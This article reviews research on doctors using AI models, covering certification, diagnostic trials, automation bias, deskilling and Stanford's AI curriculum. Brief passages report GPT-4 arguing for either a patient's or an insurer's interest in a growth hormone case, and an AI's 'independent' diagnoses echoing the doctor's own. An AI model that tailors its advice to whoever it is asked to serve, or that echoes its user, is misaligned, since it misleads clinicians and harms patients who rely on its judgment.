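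The shortage of time also makes it harder for doctors to follow Kohane's rule, "trust but verify." Studies of AI-drafted letters to patients found no clear time savings when doctors reviewed the drafts as they were supposed to. Trials of AI note-taking also found no time savings, and in May 2025 Kohane guessed that the doctors had been unusually careful because they knew researchers were watching. Once nobody is watching, he said, people use a technology with much less inspection, "for the better and for the worse." If he is right, the time savings that hospitals hope for may come partly from doctors checking less. Doctors who have been trained to review drafts still need their hospitals to give them time to do it.

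Kohane thinks AI could restore some of the scrutiny that doctors have lost. During his training, doctors met after clinic to criticize each other's decisions, but those meetings have mostly disappeared. He would like AI to challenge doctors in the same way, and he argues that a disagreement is worth discussing even when the AI is wrong.

### Certifying AI as hospitals train residents

Kohane thinks medicine is running out of doctors. In his own specialty, pediatric endocrinology, only about half of the training places fill each year. He believes patients with several specialists need one authority to coordinate their care. In August 2025, he said that for "very lucky people" that authority will be a human with AI's help, but for most it will realistically be an AI system. Hospitals would certify such systems through "trial by fire," putting them into clinics as they do residents.

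In May, Kohane had sketched how this might work. A system that was only fairly good would not be allowed to work alone, but it could be once it had done a task a thousand times. Lee was skeptical. He said that licensing a human doctor rests on things no exam tests, such as common sense and caring about life. Kohane answered that AI should be compared with real doctors, who also learn on the job and get better results at procedures they perform often.

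Physicians would have plenty to supervise at first, because someone has to judge those thousand cases. But residents eventually finish training and practice on their own, so Kohane's comparison implies that supervision will eventually end for each task. He already sees this happening at Doctronic, a company he praised in March 2026. Its AI checks what else a patient takes, then renews certain prescriptions in one US state without a call to the doctor. He expects AI to handle routine blood pressure follow-ups without a doctor too.

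The comparison with residents has some weak points. A careless resident harms a limited number of patients, but a faulty AI system can repeat its error in every hospital that uses it. Companies often replace their models, and a thousand good cases with one version may be weak evidence of how the next will perform. Certification would have to start again after a major update, and the shortage of doctors makes it harder to find people to do this. MedLog would help, because a few physicians could review records from many clinics instead of watching each decision.

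A long record of good results would not answer the question of values either. In the growth hormone case, GPT-4 could defend both of its answers on medical grounds. A reviewer who looked only for medical errors might have approved the system in either role without asking whether it was serving the boy or his insurer.

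## Does training make doctors better at working with AI?

Kohane's rule that doctors should "trust but verify" assumes that a doctor and an AI model do better together than either does alone. A trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2024 gave this idea little support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 American doctors diagnose difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

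### What the 2024 paper measured

Twenty-six attending physicians, who had finished their training, and 24 residents took part in late 2023. The researchers recruited them through Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases came from real patients but had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them. All the doctors could use Google and their usual reference works, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

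The 2-point difference may be due to chance. The results are consistent with anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain, so, as the review *Augmentation or erosion* notes, the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it. The test was easier for GPT-4 than work in a clinic would have been. The researchers had refined its prompt beforehand, and clinicians had already selected and written up the relevant facts, so it did not have to interview a patient.

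GPT-4 helped more when doctors had to decide how to manage a patient's care. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors that began the same month, those with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher on such questions.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess tested a later OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency patients, at three points between triage and admission to the hospital. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model outperformed two experienced physicians overall, using only the records available at the time. Epocrates reported that it scored 89 percent on management cases, compared with 41 percent for doctors using GPT-4 and 34 percent for doctors using conventional resources. A doctor who gets little out of a model therefore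 misses more potential benefit now than doctors did in 2023.

### Inexperienced users or an awkward tool

Adam Rodman, a senior author of the 2024 paper, blames inexperience. In the Harvard Gazette's *Machine healing*, he said that only 10 percent of the doctors were experienced users and that the rest had received only basic training. When he read the transcripts, he found that most of the doctors had used GPT-4 to look up facts. Rodman thinks doctors with a tricky case would do better to ask the model what they are missing and how they could be wrong.

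The trial's data slightly support his view. Among doctors who already used ChatGPT more than once a month, those with GPT-4 scored about 5 points higher than those without it, while less frequent users gained nothing. But only 21 doctors used ChatGPT that often, so a gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

Kohane puts more of the blame on the tool. On Microsoft Research's podcast in August 2025, he heard a clip of Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, describing a similar result in round numbers: 75 percent for doctors, 80 percent for doctors with ChatGPT and 90 percent for ChatGPT alone. Kohane said it takes "an enormous amount of energy" to give a model the right context, and that stopping to do so breaks a doctor's train of thought. He compared the doctor to a new cyclist who suddenly notices he is balancing on two wheels and falls over. He called this "a very hard human-computer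 engineering problem" and expects a real change only when AI listens all the time and steps in by itself.

The two explanations overlap. Kohane accepts that a good programmer gets more out of an AI coding tool by prompting it well, and Goh and colleagues suggested both teaching doctors to write prompts and building ready-made prompts into hospital software. But if inexperience is the main problem, a course should bring doctors close to the model's own score. If the main problem is the work of operating a chatbot, a better tool should help doctors who have never taken a course.

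### Twenty hours of instruction

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Pakistani university LUMS, led a trial in which every doctor first completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognize its mistakes. The researchers then gave a random half of the doctors access to GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, for up to six written cases. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for the 58 who finished. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4 percent and those without it scored 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points.

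This difference is larger than the 2-point difference in the American trial, but the course may not be the reason. Doctors in both groups of the Pakistani trial had taken it, so the trial measured the effect of access to AI on trained doctors. Untrained doctors might have gained just as much. The Pakistani doctors also had more room to improve, since they scored far lower without AI than the American doctors did, although differences in cases and grading may explain some of that gap.

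The remaining gap between the doctors and the model is more informative. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors using it. In the American trial, the median scores of GPT-4 and of the doctors using it were 16 points apart. The comparison is rough because the models and doctors were different, but it does not suggest that 20 hours of training solved the problem.

The doctors outperformed GPT-4o in 31 percent of cases. Qazi said these involved red flags and details of the patient's situation that the model seems to have missed. Doctors who overruled the model in those cases and followed it in the rest would have beaten it comfortably. But it is hard to tell the two kinds of case apart. On average, the trained doctors lost more than they gained by departing from the model.

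An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues from results like these that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also tends to be better than people and AI together. Medical Economics took this to imply that physicians who oversee AI might make care worse. The average scores in Pakistan fit this argument. However, a hospital that removed the doctors would lose whatever they had noticed in the other 31 percent of cases, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor can notice about a patient.

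### A tool that asks for the doctor's opinion

The best evidence for Kohane's explanation comes from a 2026 trial that reused the American study's cases and scoring. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used a long system prompt to change how GPT-4 worked with doctors. The doctor and the AI each analyzed the case. The AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticized each diagnosis and invited discussion. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and 43 saw it afterwards.

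Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for doctors who used conventional resources. The AI alone scored about 90 percent, though its lead was not statistically clear. Everett and colleagues attribute the doctors' gains to the design, because both the unaided doctors and the AI alone scored about the same as in the earlier trial. Fourteen of the doctors who saw the AI's analysis second typed in only what the study required, but all fourteen changed their answers after reading the analysis.

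The case for the design has weaknesses. About 39 percent of these doctors used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16 percent of the doctors in 2023, so Rodman's explanation could account for some of the improvement. The 75 percent figure also came from the same 43 doctors' first answers, before they saw the AI's analysis, and a second look at a case may help even without AI. When the analysis came second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 percent of cases, though they rose in 36 percent.

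The trial also exposed a problem with Rodman's advice to use AI for a second opinion. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. The doctor's diagnoses apparently influenced the AI's list, so its agreement was weaker evidence that the doctor was right than it seemed. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should ask for it before revealing a diagnosis.

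*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested something closer to the tool Kohane wants. In this randomized study, an AI system made spoken suggestions during simulated appointments, while doctors were still asking questions and forming their first ideas. The researchers concluded that the value of diagnostic AI may depend on how it fits into a doctor's thinking as well as on the model. They also found a sign that doctors relied on it too much, and advice that takes no effort to get may be easier to accept without checking.

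### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, studied 44 doctors who had also taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically. In summer 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Because automation bias is hard to study when the AI's advice is good, the researchers put deliberate mistakes into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

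Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the other. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference in scores on the other three was about 28 points.

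Doctors who had recently learned to look for mistakes still missed many of them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse. To find out, researchers would have to assign the training at random and then give both groups the same flawed advice.

Other research suggests that junior trainees and people working outside their specialty are more likely to agree with a wrong AI answer, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help and sometimes make a wrong answer more convincing, which weakens the case for courses that simply tell doctors to read the model's reasoning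 carefully.

### Skills that fade or never form

Automation bias can spoil a single decision, while deskilling is the gradual loss of a skill by people who let a machine exercise it for them. Some of the best evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where software can point out adenomas, growths that may become cancer. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, a critical care physician in Boston, described a study of this on WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI*. After doctors had become used to the software, researchers took it away, and the doctors found fewer adenomas. Abdulnour put the drop at 30 percent but did not say whether he meant percentage points or a share of the earlier rate. The size of the effect may also not carry over to language models, because spotting growths on a screen differs from working out a diagnosis.

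Rodman worries about students, who have no skill to lose yet. He says he can tell where a model has gone wrong because he made many mistakes as a resident and learned from them. If students use AI that automates this work, he asked, "how are they going to learn?" He thinks the danger remains even if the AI is better than they are on average. Such students might score well for years, and the gap in their training would show only when the model failed. The trials of training do not show whether he is right, because they tested licensed doctors who had learned medicine before taking a short course on AI.

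Morgan Cheatham, a new doctor, thinks the delay before students use AI can be short, at least for some tasks. In *Navigating medical education in the era of generative AI* (Lee, Cheatham and Chen), he called for required AI training at medical schools and said students should learn to write a clinical note themselves, then start using an AI note-taker within weeks. Cheatham is also a partner at Breyer Capital, the investment firm that supports the AIM track, and has led investments in medical AI companies. A few weeks may well be enough to learn how to put a note together, but Rodman was talking about diagnostic judgment, which he built up over years of residency.

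### What doctors ask, and what Stanford teaches

Two-thirds of American physicians used AI in some way by 2024, nearly double the number a year earlier, according to American Medical Association figures that WBUR cited. A *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions, found that its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. That total includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants and covers only one product, so it is not a count of all doctors who use AI.

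About 52 percent of the questions concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, and only 13.9 percent concerned diagnosis. Most of the trials of trained doctors and redesigned tools have concentrated on diagnosis, which is a fairly small share of what people ask about. Clinicians also often asked about areas outside their specialty, where they need the most help but are also more likely to accept a wrong answer.

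Medical schools have been slow to respond. One study cited by WBUR found that only 14 percent of American medical schools had a generative AI curriculum in 2024. *AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 articles on AI teaching and found mostly isolated courses and workshops. One three-day course left radiology residents feeling more confident and knowledgeable, but such gains may fade without practice. Confidence is also a poor measure of success if the danger is that doctors trust AI too much.

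Stanford now requires an AI curriculum for all its medical and physician assistant students. Lloyd Minor, the medical school's dean, told WBUR in December 2025 that it covers how language models work, how they differ from an internet search and from each other, and how to question them. Like Kohane, he wants students to learn by using the models. Students also practice interviewing a language model that plays a patient, and get feedback on their questions. Stanford keeps much of the material online to make updates possible as models change, and it shares the curriculum with a new medical school in Arkansas.

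Stanford has kept traditional medical knowledge at the core of its degree because Minor believes doctors need it to question a model. This partly answers Rodman, although a student can attend the same lectures as before and still have AI do the practice cases. The simulated patient may help more, since the student has to decide what to ask. Minor did not say whether Stanford tests its students with wrong AI advice, as the researchers in Pakistan tested their doctors.
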